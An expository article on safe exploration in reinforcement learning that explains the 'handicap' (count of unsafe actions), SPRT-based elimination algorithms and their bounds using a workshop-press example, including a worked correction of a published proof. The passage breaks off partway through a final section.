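# Constant-handicap guarantees in reinforcement learning: when safe exploration needs only a bounded number of unsafe actions

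## What is a constant handicap, and how does it differ from low regret?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, usually called the learner or agent, receives a reward after each action, a number that measures how well the action went. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. At the start the learner does not know what its actions do, so it must divide its time between trying actions it knows little about (exploration) and repeating those that have worked best so far (exploitation).

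A learner exploring without knowing which actions are harmful usually finds out by taking some of them. These mistakes do no damage in a simulator but can do a lot in a factory or a clinic, so it matters how many harmful actions the learner must take and whether that number ever stops growing. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) call this number the "handicap" and prove that it can stay below a fixed bound if the learner accepts losing some safe actions.

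### Bandits, Markov decision processes and a workshop

Suppose a workshop must run one of its three presses each hour. Press A earns 5 an hour and jams in 2% of its runs, press B earns 8 and jams in 5%, and press C earns 10 and jams in 30%. A jam spoils the work, and the owner tolerates a jam rate of at most 10%. The learner that picks the press knows the 10% limit but none of the other figures.

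This is a multi-armed bandit problem. The learner repeatedly chooses, or "pulls", one of a fixed set of actions, called arms, whose random outcomes follow unknown probabilities. The name comes from the slot machine, which Murphy explains gamblers call a bandit because it takes their money. Only what the learner has found out carries over from one hour to the next.

If the presses heat the room, and a hot room makes every press jam more often, then this hour's choice changes next hour's risks, and a bandit no longer describes the problem. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and moves the learner to a new state (here, a cool or hot room) with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Terms are easier to define for bandits because any harm shows up immediately and can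 be attributed to the arm that caused it.

### Counting unsafe actions

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, record harm as a signal separate from the reward. After each round the learner sees $D = 1$ if damage occurred and $D = 0$ if not. Arm $a$ has a damage probability $\mu_a$, unknown to the learner. The operator sets a threshold $\mu$, the highest acceptable damage probability, and an arm is unsafe if $\mu_a > \mu$.

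An unsafe action and an unsafe event are therefore different things. Running press C is an unsafe action every time, including the 70% of runs in which nothing goes wrong. A jam on press B is an unsafe event, but running press B was a perfectly acceptable choice. The handicap counts actions. Writing $A_\tau$ for the arm chosen in round $\tau$, the handicap after $t$ rounds is

$$H_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathbb{1}\{\mu_{A_\tau}>\mu\},$$

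where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The learner's choices depend on random outcomes, so $H_t$ is random too, and the theorems mostly concern its expected value. If $N_a(t)$ is the number of times arm $a$ has been pulled by round $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{a}P(A_\tau=a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\mu_a>\mu\}$$

$$=\sum_{a:\,\mu_a>\mu}\;\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}P(A_\tau=a)=\sum_{a:\,\mu_a>\mu}\mathbb{E}[N_a(t)].$$

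The first line adds up the probability of choosing an unsafe arm in each round. The second swaps the order of the sums, and the probabilities of choosing one particular arm add up to its expected number of pulls. To bound the handicap, it is therefore enough to bound the expected number of pulls of each unsafe arm separately.

A learner has a constant handicap if there is a number $c$ with $\mathbb{E}[H_t]\le c$ for every $t$. "Constant" means that $c$ does not depend on $t$, though it may well be larger when there are more unsafe arms or when they are hard to tell from safe ones.

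### One sequence, four scores

Three other quantities are often used to measure safety. The simplest is the number of damage events. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best permitted action from the start. In the workshop, that action is press B. Constraint violation is the amount by which expected damage exceeds its limit, whereas the handicap is a count of unsafe actions. Suppose the learner runs the presses in the order C, A, B, C, B, C, A, B, and jams happen to occur in hours four and five.

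| Hour | Press | Damage event | Unsafe action | Regret | Expected damage minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 1 | −2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 | +3 | −0.08 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 1 | −2 | +0.20 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 6 | C | 0 | 1 | −2 | +0.20 |
| 7 | A | 0 | 0 | +3 | −0.08 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 0 | +0.29 |

The regret is zero because press C earns more than the best permitted press, and in this sequence its extra profit exactly offsets the profit lost while running press A. Neither regret nor handicap bounds the other. A learner that always ran press C would have negative regret, but its handicap would rise by one every hour. A learner that always ran press A would have a handicap of zero, but its regret would reach 3 million after a million hours.

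Under some definitions of regret, low regret does limit the number of unsafe actions. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022), where the arms can be doses of a drug, defines regret so that the extra benefit of an unsafe dose doesn't reduce it and every unsafe pull adds to it. How tightly this limits unsafe pulls depends on how fast the regret may grow.

The last column also has an offsetting problem. The three runs of press C exceed the limit by 0.60 in total, but the cautious hours reduce that total to 0.29. Enough time on press A would make it negative, so it matters whether a violation measure lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones.

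Damage events are the harm itself and can be observed, but counting them mixes bad choices with bad luck. For any threshold above zero, the count can keep growing even when the learner behaves perfectly. Press B, run for a million hours, produces about 50,000 jams and a handicap of zero. A bound on unsafe actions therefore guarantees a bound on damage events only when $\mu = 0$, because then a safe arm never causes damage. The handicap can't be observed in the workshop because it depends on the true $\mu_a$, so it is used in proofs and in simulations where the experimenter has set the probabilities.

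### Growth rates

Theorists judge a learner mainly by how fast its score rises with the number of rounds $T$. The rates that matter here look like this:

| Growth | Formula | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $T/10$ | 100 | 100,000 |
| Square root | $\sqrt{T}$ | 32 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln T$ | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If regret grows linearly, the learner makes the same share of mistakes in its last thousand rounds as in its first. With any slower rate, the share of mistakes falls towards zero. The best possible worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, $T$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the rate as $\sqrt{AT}$ for a bandit with $A$ arms, and Murphy gives a similar square-root rate for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Regret can grow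 logarithmically when the arms are fixed and differ by a definite gap, because telling them apart then gets no harder over time.

Regret is a weak safety guarantee because even regret that grows logarithmically has no upper limit. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) observe in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a regret bound limits only the sum of the shortfalls, so it does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. Since the best possible bounds grow with time, an algorithm with optimal regret may also keep making mistakes of any size forever. In drug treatment, their example, a rare severe complication and a common minor side effect can add up to the same regret.

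A constant handicap is similar to a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which sets a fixed bound that holds with high probability on the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the best one by more than a set margin. The handicap also counts choices that cross a threshold, but the threshold is on damage instead of reward.

However, counting unsafe pulls does not by itself give a constant bound. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits* also bounds the number of times its algorithms play any unsafe arm, which is the handicap, but the bound is logarithmic. Those algorithms also look for the best safe arm, and Castellano and colleagues stress that finding the best arm requires pulling the others a number of times that grows logarithmically without bound.

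The practical benefit of a constant bound over a logarithmic one depends on the numbers. In the table, the constant is 20, which is larger than the logarithm at both a thousand and a million rounds. The logarithm passes 20 only after about 485 million rounds. A constant bound is eventually smaller if learning never ends, but a logarithmic bound with a small multiplier may be better for a machine with a short working life.

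### Three strengths of promise

A bound can hold in expectation, with high probability or with probability one, and these are easy to confuse.

A bound in expectation limits the average over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole learning process, so individual runs can do much worse. If the expected handicap is at most 20, a run has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 200. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean.

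For a small, fixed failure probability $\delta$, a high-probability bound limits the score in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. It puts no limit on the score in the remaining runs. Suppose the learner gets stuck on press C forever in 1% of runs. Even if the other 99% satisfied an excellent bound, the expected handicap after a million hours would be at least 10,000 and still rising linearly. Similarly, Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet a high-probability regret bound and still have expected regret that grows linearly.

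An event happens with probability one, or "almost surely", when the exceptions have a total probability of zero. For example, a fair coin tossed for ever eventually comes up heads with probability one, although no fixed number of tosses guarantees it. Similarly, the elimination test of Castellano and colleagues eventually flags every unsafe arm with probability one, but with no deadline. Their 2021 paper criticises methods that first map out the safe region in a trial stage of limited length, because such a stage can give only high-probability guarantees, and a catastrophe may fall within the remaining probability $\delta$. The criticism is fair, but the test's own guarantee is about eventually detecting unsafe arms, and harm can still occur before then.

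If the expected handicap stays below a constant $c$ at every time, then with probability one the unsafe actions eventually stop. The handicap never decreases, so the expectation of its final value is also at most $c$, and a quantity with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. The converse is false, because the number of unsafe actions can be finite in every run and still have an infinite expectation.

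### From "handicap" to "exposure"

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada posted the first paper, *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, on 1 October 2020, and it later appeared at the American Control Conference. Its central claim is that a learner can come to act safely, even with probability-one guarantees, without an "unbounded number of exploratory trials", if it gives up a little optimality. The argument is that a learner that only needs to know whether an arm is on the wrong side of a threshold can find out in finite time, without estimating the arm's exact value. The paper counts successes, so a safe arm is one with a high probability of a good result. The definitions above count failures instead, to match the later work.

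Castellano and colleagues chose "handicap" in the dictionary sense of a disadvantage that makes achievement unusually difficult. In the longer paper, posted in May 2021 with Hancheng Min as a fourth author, they called the same sum over rounds the "exposure", in the sense of being unprotected, and extended the count to MDPs. The journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2023, still has "handicap" in a figure caption.

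The paper shows that learning safe actions is a different and easier problem than finding the best action. It does not dispute the known result that finding the best action takes unlimited trials. The Swanson School of Engineering's *Engineering Safer Machine Learning* (2023), a University of Pittsburgh news release about the journal version, put the claim more strongly. In it, Bazerque said that the work challenges a prevailing belief that learning safe actions takes unlimited trials, although the known result concerns finding the best action.

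It is easier partly because a learner can keep its handicap small just by discarding machines. A learner that scrapped all three presses on the first morning would have a handicap of zero, but the workshop would have no presses left. The 2020 paper therefore also reports the "safety ratio" (later the "conservation ratio"), the share of comfortably safe machines still in use. An elimination rule that discards machines sooner lowers the handicap but also removes more presses like A and B.

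## How can a learner discard every unsafe action after finitely many tries?

Castellano and colleagues propose two elimination algorithms. In both, the learner starts with a list of every arm, pulls only arms on the list, and permanently removes an arm once its record looks bad enough. A removed arm adds nothing more to the handicap, so it only remains to show that each unsafe arm is pulled finitely many times on average. How bad the record must be depends on whether the threshold $\mu$ is zero.

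### When no damage is acceptable

If $\mu=0$, a single damage event proves that an arm is unsafe. The algorithm for this case, the "flawless inspector", pulls any arm on its list and removes that arm if $D=1$. It never removes a safe arm, because a safe arm never produces $D=1$.

Let $N_a$ be the number of pulls an unsafe arm $a$ takes to show its first damage. That damage comes on pull $n$ if $n-1$ harmless pulls precede it, so

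$$\mathbb{E}[N_a]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}n\,(1-\mu_a)^{n-1}\mu_a=\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

The sum has a quick check. The learner always makes one pull, and with probability $1-\mu_a$ it is then back where it started, so $\mathbb{E}[N_a]=1+(1-\mu_a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_a]$, which has the same solution. The expected handicap is the sum of the expected pulls of the unsafe arms, so at every time $t$

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]\le\sum_{a:\,\mu_a>0}\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

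Suppose three unsafe arms have damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The learner needs on average $2+10+100=112$ unsafe pulls to discard them, but only three of those pulls cause damage, one per arm. The least dangerous arm accounts for 100 of the 112 pulls. A pull of the 1% arm adds as much to the handicap as a pull of the 50% arm, so a large handicap in this setting mostly reflects arms that rarely cause damage. The number of pulls also varies widely, and in about one run in twenty the 1% arm takes more than 300 pulls to discard.

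This bound depends on the unknown $\mu_a$, so an operator who can't rule out an arm that fails once in a million pulls can't put a useful number on the handicap in advance. In their 2020 paper, Castellano and colleagues give this as a reason to allow a positive threshold. Another, practical reason is that nearly all machines fail sometimes. In the workshop, even press A jams in 2% of its runs, so an inspector who tolerates no jams would eventually scrap all three presses.

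### Adding up evidence against an arm

With a threshold of 10%, one jam proves very little. The learner has to tell a press that jams too often from a good press on a bad day, and the "relaxed inspector" does this with a version of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. For each arm the test compares two hypotheses:

$$\mathcal{H}_0:\ \mu_a\le\mu-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{H}_1:\ \mu_a>\mu.$$

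The slack $\varepsilon$ is a margin that separates arms the operator wants to keep from arms the operator wants to drop. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of dropping an arm that satisfies $\mathcal{H}_0$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Put every arm on the list and give each a score $\Lambda_a=0$.
2. Choose an arm from the list, pull it and observe $D$.
3. If $D=1$, add $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ to the arm's score. If $D=0$, subtract $\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$.
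4. If the score has reached $\log(1/\alpha)$, strike the arm off.
5. Go back to step 2.

The score $\Lambda_a$ is a log-likelihood ratio, so $e^{\Lambda_a}$ is how many times more probable the arm's record would be if its damage probability were $\mu$ than if it were $\mu-\varepsilon$. All logarithms are natural.

Take $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Each damage event adds 0.693 to the score, each harmless pull subtracts 0.054, and the limit is 2.303, at which point the record is ten times more probable under the higher rate. One damage event therefore cancels about thirteen harmless pulls. The 2020 paper rewrites the rule as a count of failures, and with these settings the learner drops an arm once it has produced at least $3.08+0.0724\,n$ damage events in $n$ pulls. In whole numbers:

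| Damage events | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the arm if they occur within this many pulls | 12 | 26 | 40 | 54 | 67 | 95 |

Wald's original test also has a lower limit, at which the tester accepts $\mathcal{H}_0$ and stops. The relaxed inspector has no such limit, so it can condemn an arm but never clear one. If the learner could clear an arm, it would stop checking that arm, and any fixed chance of clearing an unsafe arm by mistake could make the expected handicap grow linearly, as it does for a learner that gets stuck on press C in 1% of runs. The learner also loses little by never accepting $\mathcal{H}_0$. Every extra sample is extra work for a factory inspector, but this learner is using the arms anyway, and each use supplies another observation.

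### Why unsafe arms go and most safe arms stay

Consider an unsafe arm that the learner keeps pulling. The average change in its score per pull is

$$R_a=\mu_a\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}-(1-\mu_a)\log\frac{1-\mu+\varepsilon}{1-\mu}.$$

This average rises with $\mu_a$. At $\mu_a=\mu$ it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)$. For any two probabilities $p$ and $q$ this divergence is

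$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. Every unsafe arm therefore has $R_a\ge\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)>0$. By the law of large numbers the score divided by the number of pulls tends to $R_a$, so the score itself grows without limit and passes $\log(1/\alpha)$ with probability one.

For the safe arms, Castellano and colleagues group all possible infinite histories by when the learner would drop the arm, then compare each group's probability under the two rates. A shorter proof uses Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a gambler's fortune in a fair game ever reaches a given level. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) use this inequality in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* to derive the error guarantee for the same one-sided test.

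The fortune here is the ratio $e^{\Lambda_a}$, which starts at 1. If the arm's damage probability is exactly $\mu-\varepsilon$, the average factor by which the next pull multiplies the ratio is

$$(\mu-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}+(1-\mu+\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}=\mu+(1-\mu)=1.$$

In the example, the ratio doubles with probability 5% and otherwise shrinks to 94.7% of its value, so it changes by an average factor of 1 per pull. For an arm safer than $\mu-\varepsilon$, the ratio doubles less often, so the average factor is below 1. Suppose we freeze the ratio when it first reaches $1/\alpha$, the point at which the arm is dropped. Its average after $n$ pulls is still at most 1. The histories in which it has reached $1/\alpha$ contribute at least $1/\alpha$ times their total probability to that average, so their total probability is at most $\alpha$. This holds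 for every $n$, so the probability of ever dropping the arm is also at most $\alpha$.

In the workshop, press A (2%) and press B (5%) both have at least a 90% chance of staying in use forever. The learner is certain to drop press C (30%) eventually if it keeps running that press.

Arms inside the slack get no such promise. The two papers' bounds say nothing about an arm with $\mu-\varepsilon<\mu_a\le\mu$, and Castellano and colleagues call the test "inconclusive" there. The formula for $R_a$ is more specific. With the settings above, $R_a$ is positive for any arm with a damage probability over 7.24%, so the learner will eventually drop a press that jams in 8% of its runs, even though the owner tolerates 10%. A press that jams in 6% of its runs may survive, but its chance of doing so can be below 90%. (Some risk to safe arms is unavoidable for any rule that catches every unsafe one.)

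### How many pulls does each unsafe arm get?

Dropping an arm with probability one doesn't by itself bound the expected handicap. For that, Castellano and colleagues state that each unsafe arm receives on average at most

$$1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}$$

pulls. In the example the divergence is 0.02065 and the bound is about 112 pulls. (It is a coincidence that the flawless example also came to 112.) The bound contains only numbers that the operator has chosen, which makes it far more useful than $1/\mu_a$. Unfortunately the last step of the proof, in Appendix B of the journal paper, has a mistake, and the bound is too low.

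Let $T$ be the pull on which the score of an unsafe arm first reaches the limit. The proof starts from Wald's identity, which says that the average of a sum with a random number of terms is the average number of terms times the average term, provided that the decision to stop uses only what has already happened. Here it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Lambda_T]=\mathbb{E}[T]\,R_a.$$

So an upper bound on the average final score gives an upper bound on the average number of pulls. Castellano and colleagues split the final score into the score before the last pull, which was still below $\log(1/\alpha)$, and the change on the last pull. They then take the average of that last change to be $R_a$, the average change on an ordinary pull.

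But the last pull is always a damage event, because harmless pulls lower the score and so cannot bring it to the limit. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads always finishes on heads, although half of all tosses are tails. In the example, the last pull always adds 0.693 to the score, while an ordinary pull of an arm at the threshold adds 0.021 on average. The proof in the 2020 paper contains the same step.

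With the right value for the last change, the final score is below $\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$, and Wald's identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}}{R_a}\le\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

Wald's identity requires $\mathbb{E}[T]$ to be finite. We can prove this by first applying the identity to the smaller of $T$ and a fixed number $n$. This gives the same bound for every $n$, so letting $n$ grow shows that $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is finite.

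The corrected bound for the example is about 145 pulls. The table compares the two bounds for an arm just above a threshold of $\mu=0.1$.

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | Slack $\varepsilon$ | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 112 | 145 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 224 | 257 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 910 | 997 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.1 | 38.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 7.3 | 18.8 |

The last two rows show the mistake without any algebra. An arm that causes damage on just over 10% of its pulls takes about 10 pulls on average to cause its first damage event. The learner can't drop the arm before then, so an average of 6 or 7 pulls is impossible. Nobody would choose $\alpha=0.9$ in practice, since it allows the learner to discard nine in ten safe arms, but $\alpha=0.1$ is a normal choice.

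The published figure is also too low in the first row, though by less. The score usually passes the limit by some amount, called the overshoot. By Wald's identity, the average number of pulls is $\log(1/\alpha)$ plus the average overshoot, all divided by $R_a$. The published bound holds at the threshold only if the average overshoot is at most 0.0207. In about 12% of histories, the learner drops the arm at its fourth or fifth damage event, within the first 26 pulls. Summed individually, the overshoots in these histories alone contribute 0.025 to the average, which already exceeds 0.0207. The typical overshoot among them is about 0.22. If later drops overshoot by a similar amount, the true average is near 122 pulls, so the corrected bound of 145 is valid but generous.

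Overshoot is a common problem in this branch of statistics. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, covers his general inequality for overshoot and his later work on setting a test's limits to allow for it. The inspector doesn't need these results, because its overshoot can't exceed the fixed amount by which its score rises each time.

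The corrected bound also has the right limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$. A single damage event adds more and more to the score, and Castellano and colleagues prove that the relaxed inspector becomes the flawless one. The term $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ then dominates the numerator and denominator of the corrected bound, which tends to $1/\mu$, the average number of pulls the flawless inspector needs for an arm with damage probability $\mu$. The published bound tends to 1, which would be correct only if every unsafe arm caused damage on its first pull.

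None of this threatens the main result. If $M$ of the arms are unsafe, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]\le M\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)}$$

for every $t$. The right-hand side doesn't contain $t$, so the handicap is still constant, just with a larger constant than the papers give.

### Could a better test do it in fewer pulls?

For arms near the threshold there is little left to gain. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit for every test of this kind, meaning every test that flags a safe arm with probability at most $\alpha$ and an unsafe one with probability one. Applied to the inspector's hypotheses, it says that an unsafe arm must receive on average at least

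$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu-\varepsilon)}$$

pulls. For an arm at the threshold in the running example this comes to 111.5, so the published bound would have put the inspector within a single pull of perfection.

For arms far above the threshold, however, the inspector can need many more runs than the lower limit. With the true $R_a$ for press C, which jams in 30% of its runs, the inspector needs between 13.5 and 17.6 runs on average to drop it, while the lower limit of Agrawal and colleagues is 7.1. The gap arises because the inspector's score always compares a jam rate of 10% with one of 5%, and neither describes press C well.

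Drug and vaccine regulators face a similar problem, since they don't know in advance how harmful a bad product will be. One method they use, the "maximised" SPRT, replaces the fixed alternative with whatever excess rate best fits the data so far. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes this test as also one-sided, with the score set to zero whenever the estimated effect is not harmful. However, analysts fix the number of looks at the data in advance and compute the limit from that number, so a learner that runs for ever could not use the test unchanged.

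A smaller reduction in unsafe pulls needs no new hypotheses. Because of overshoot, the inspector drops fewer safe arms than $\alpha$ allows, and Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use the remaining allowance. They cap the ratio at $1/\alpha$, which lowers its average without changing when the test stops, and then enlarge each multiplying factor until the average is back at 1. The resulting "boosted" test never stops later than the original and has the same guarantee for safe arms. On the same outcomes, a learner using it would never pull an unsafe arm more often than the relaxed inspector does, and would sometimes pull it less often.

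The operator's settings matter more than either refinement. In the table above, cutting the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound less than twice as large, but cutting the slack from 0.05 to 0.02 makes it about seven times as large. The bound depends on the logarithm of the tolerance. For small slack the divergence is roughly $\varepsilon^2/(2\mu(1-\mu))$, so halving the slack about quadruples the number of unsafe pulls. An operator can therefore lose fewer comfortably safe arms with fairly few extra unsafe pulls, but sparing arms close to the threshold takes many more.

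### The thousand-arm simulations

Both papers test the relaxed inspector on 1,000 arms with damage probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. The threshold was 0.1, so about half the arms were unsafe. The learner chose uniformly among the arms still on its list, and the results are averages over 16 runs.

In the 2020 paper, with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the handicap and the share of comfortably safe arms that the learner had lost both rose at first and then levelled off for every value of $\alpha$ tried. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ gave a lower final handicap but left fewer safe arms. A repeat of the experiment in the journal paper showed the same trade-off.

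A histogram in the 2020 paper shows how many pulls each unsafe arm received with $\alpha=0.1$. Most arms left the list well before the published bound of 112 pulls, a few lasted longer, and the average was below the bound. The simulation couldn't have exposed the mistake in the bound, because few of its unsafe arms were close to the threshold. For arms spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, the lower and upper bounds for $\mathbb{E}[T]$ average 47 and 61 pulls per arm. Castellano and colleagues call the published bound loose for this reason, and add that it becomes tight when arms sit exactly at the limits of the two hypotheses. But the bound fails at the threshold, and a simulation with all the unsafe arms placed there would have shown an average above 112 pulls.

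A smaller example in the same paper shows how loose a bound without $\mu_a$ can be. Three identical arms have a damage probability of 0.2, and the operator sets $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The corrected bound that uses only the operator's settings is about 1,270 pulls per arm. When the formula uses the true damage probability, the average is between 111 and 119 pulls.

The safety ratio counts only arms whose damage probability is below the operator's limit by at least the slack. Here that means a damage probability of at most 0.05, which covers about 250 of the roughly 500 safe arms. About 138 other safe arms have damage probabilities between 0.0724 and 0.1, where the score drifts upwards, so the learner is sure to drop them eventually when $\varepsilon=0.05$. The safety ratio can therefore be close to 1 even if the learner loses more than a quarter of all the arms that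 meet the operator's actual limit.

### How long does it take to find every unsafe arm?

The bounds so far count pulls of unsafe arms, not the time between them. They hold for any rule the learner uses to choose arms from its list. An unsafe arm that the learner never pulls stays on the list but adds nothing to the handicap. To guarantee that the list eventually contains no unsafe arms, the learner has to keep pulling every arm on it.

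Castellano and colleagues state this as a condition on the rule. A strategy is $\lambda$-soft, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, if it chooses each of the $n$ arms on a list with probability at least $\lambda/n$ in every round. Choosing uniformly is 1-soft. A learner that runs the most profitable press nine times in ten, and otherwise picks uniformly from the list, is at least 0.1-soft.

In the flawless case, suppose that $K$ arms include $M$ unsafe ones, each with a damage probability of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$. The $K-M$ safe arms never leave the list, so while $m$ unsafe arms remain, each round exposes one of them with probability at least $\lambda\mu_{\text{low}}\,m/(m+K-M)$. The expected wait for the next discovery is at most the inverse of that probability. Adding up the waits from $m=M$ down to $m=1$ gives

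$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{all}}]\le\frac{M+(K-M)\,h_M}{\lambda\mu_{\text{low}}},\qquad h_M=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M.$$

The journal paper then replaces $h_M$ with $\log(M+1)$, another small error because $h_M$ is larger. A valid replacement is $1+\log M$. For example, suppose one arm has a damage probability of 0.3 and two others are flawless. A learner choosing uniformly pulls the bad arm once every three rounds on average, so it needs an average of 10 rounds to expose it. The published formula gives about 8, while the corrected one gives exactly 10.

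For the relaxed inspector the argument runs through the handicap. As long as at least one unsafe arm is on the list, at most $K-M$ safe ones are there with it, so the learner picks an unsafe arm with probability at least $\lambda/(K-M+1)$. Each round therefore adds at least that much to the expected handicap, and the handicap has a ceiling. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{all}}]\le\frac{K-M+1}{\lambda}\times\mathbb{E}[\text{final handicap}].$$

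The published version of this bound has the same mistake about the last pull, and replacing its handicap term with the corrected one fixes it. In the workshop, the final handicap is at most 17.6 on average, because only press C is unsafe. A learner that chooses uniformly discards press C within 53 hours on average, and one that is only 0.1-soft does so within 528. Exploring less makes the search longer, but the bound on hours spent running press C stays at 17.6.

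For large problems this bound is very loose. With 1,000 arms, 500 of them unsafe, and the settings used throughout, it comes to about 36 million rounds. It assumes that the learner picks an unsafe arm only about once in 500 rounds, which is true only when one unsafe arm is left and every safe arm is still on the list. In the simulations, the learner picked unsafe arms in about half of the early rounds.

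The journal paper also gives a high-probability version of the flawless result, in which the search ends within $1+\log(1/\delta)$ times the bound on its mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a 95% guarantee, this factor is about 4. The operator needs a value for $\mu_{\text{low}}$ to use this guarantee. Without one, the learner cannot tell that its search is over, because a press that has run for a month without a jam may still jam once a year.

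### What if the assumptions fail?

The guarantee requires finitely many arms, because the bound is proportional to the number of unsafe arms and the learner can't use its record of one arm to judge another. If new arms keep arriving and a fixed share of them are unsafe, the handicap keeps growing, because the learner can identify a bad arm only by pulling it. Dividing a continuous setting, such as the speed of a press, into separate arms causes the same problem. Doubling the number of speeds roughly doubles the number of unsafe ones and hence the bound, although an operator would guess that a press that jams at one speed will also jam at a slightly higher one.

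The proofs still hold if an arm's probability of damage changes from pull to pull, within limits. The argument for safe arms needs only that the chance of damage on each pull, given everything before it, is at most $\mu-\varepsilon$. The bound on unsafe pulls needs only that this chance is at least $\mu$ for an unsafe arm.

If an arm goes from safe to unsafe, its good record delays its removal. Each run of press A lowers its score by 0.039 on average, so after 1,000 runs the score is around −39. If a worn part then raises the jam rate to 30%, the learner needs about 245 more runs to drop the press, compared with 14 to 18 for a new press with the same fault. After 10,000 good runs, it would need about 2,300. No constant bounds the handicap in every case, because the handicap grows the later the fault appears.

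Stopping the score from falling below zero would let the learner react to a worn press about as quickly as to a new one, but it would remove the guarantee that safe arms survive forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The test would become a form of the CUSUM chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect changes in a process. A safe arm could no longer build up protection against bad luck. Each return to zero would give it a fresh chance of crossing the limit, and over an unlimited number of runs, any press that can jam would eventually cross it.

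If the learner sees each outcome after a known, fixed delay of $d$ rounds instead of at once, it may pull an unsafe arm up to $d$ more times before it sees the decisive damage event. The handicap therefore rises by at most $d$ per unsafe arm and stays constant.

Records that change after the learner has used them are harder to handle. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* discusses this problem in monitoring new drugs and vaccines, where sequential tests normally rely on an "anchoring assumption" that the data behind an earlier test will not change later. The inspector relies on the same assumption and cannot reverse its decisions, so if it strikes off a press for a jam that turns out to be a clerical error, the press stays off. Harm that appears only after several different actions is even harder to handle, because the learner doesn't know which arm's score to raise.

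## Why must some optimality be given up?

The relaxed inspector's three settings each give up something different. Raising the threshold $\mu$ above zero gives up some safety but no reward, because it only adds to the presses the learner may use. The slack $\varepsilon$ gives up safe arms close to the limit, and the tolerance $\alpha$ adds a small risk of giving up the other safe arms too. A learner doesn't need slack if nobody needs to know the size of the handicap in advance. But if safe arms sometimes cause damage, any learner with a constant handicap needs the tolerance.

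### Two presses with the same record

Suppose a repair has cut press C's jam rate from 30% to 20%, which is still twice the limit. Imagine a second workshop that differs only in its press C, which jams in 5% of runs. Press C earns 10 an hour in both workshops, so it is the best press the learner may use in the second. The learner doesn't know which workshop it is in, and it can find out only by running press C and observing how often it jams.

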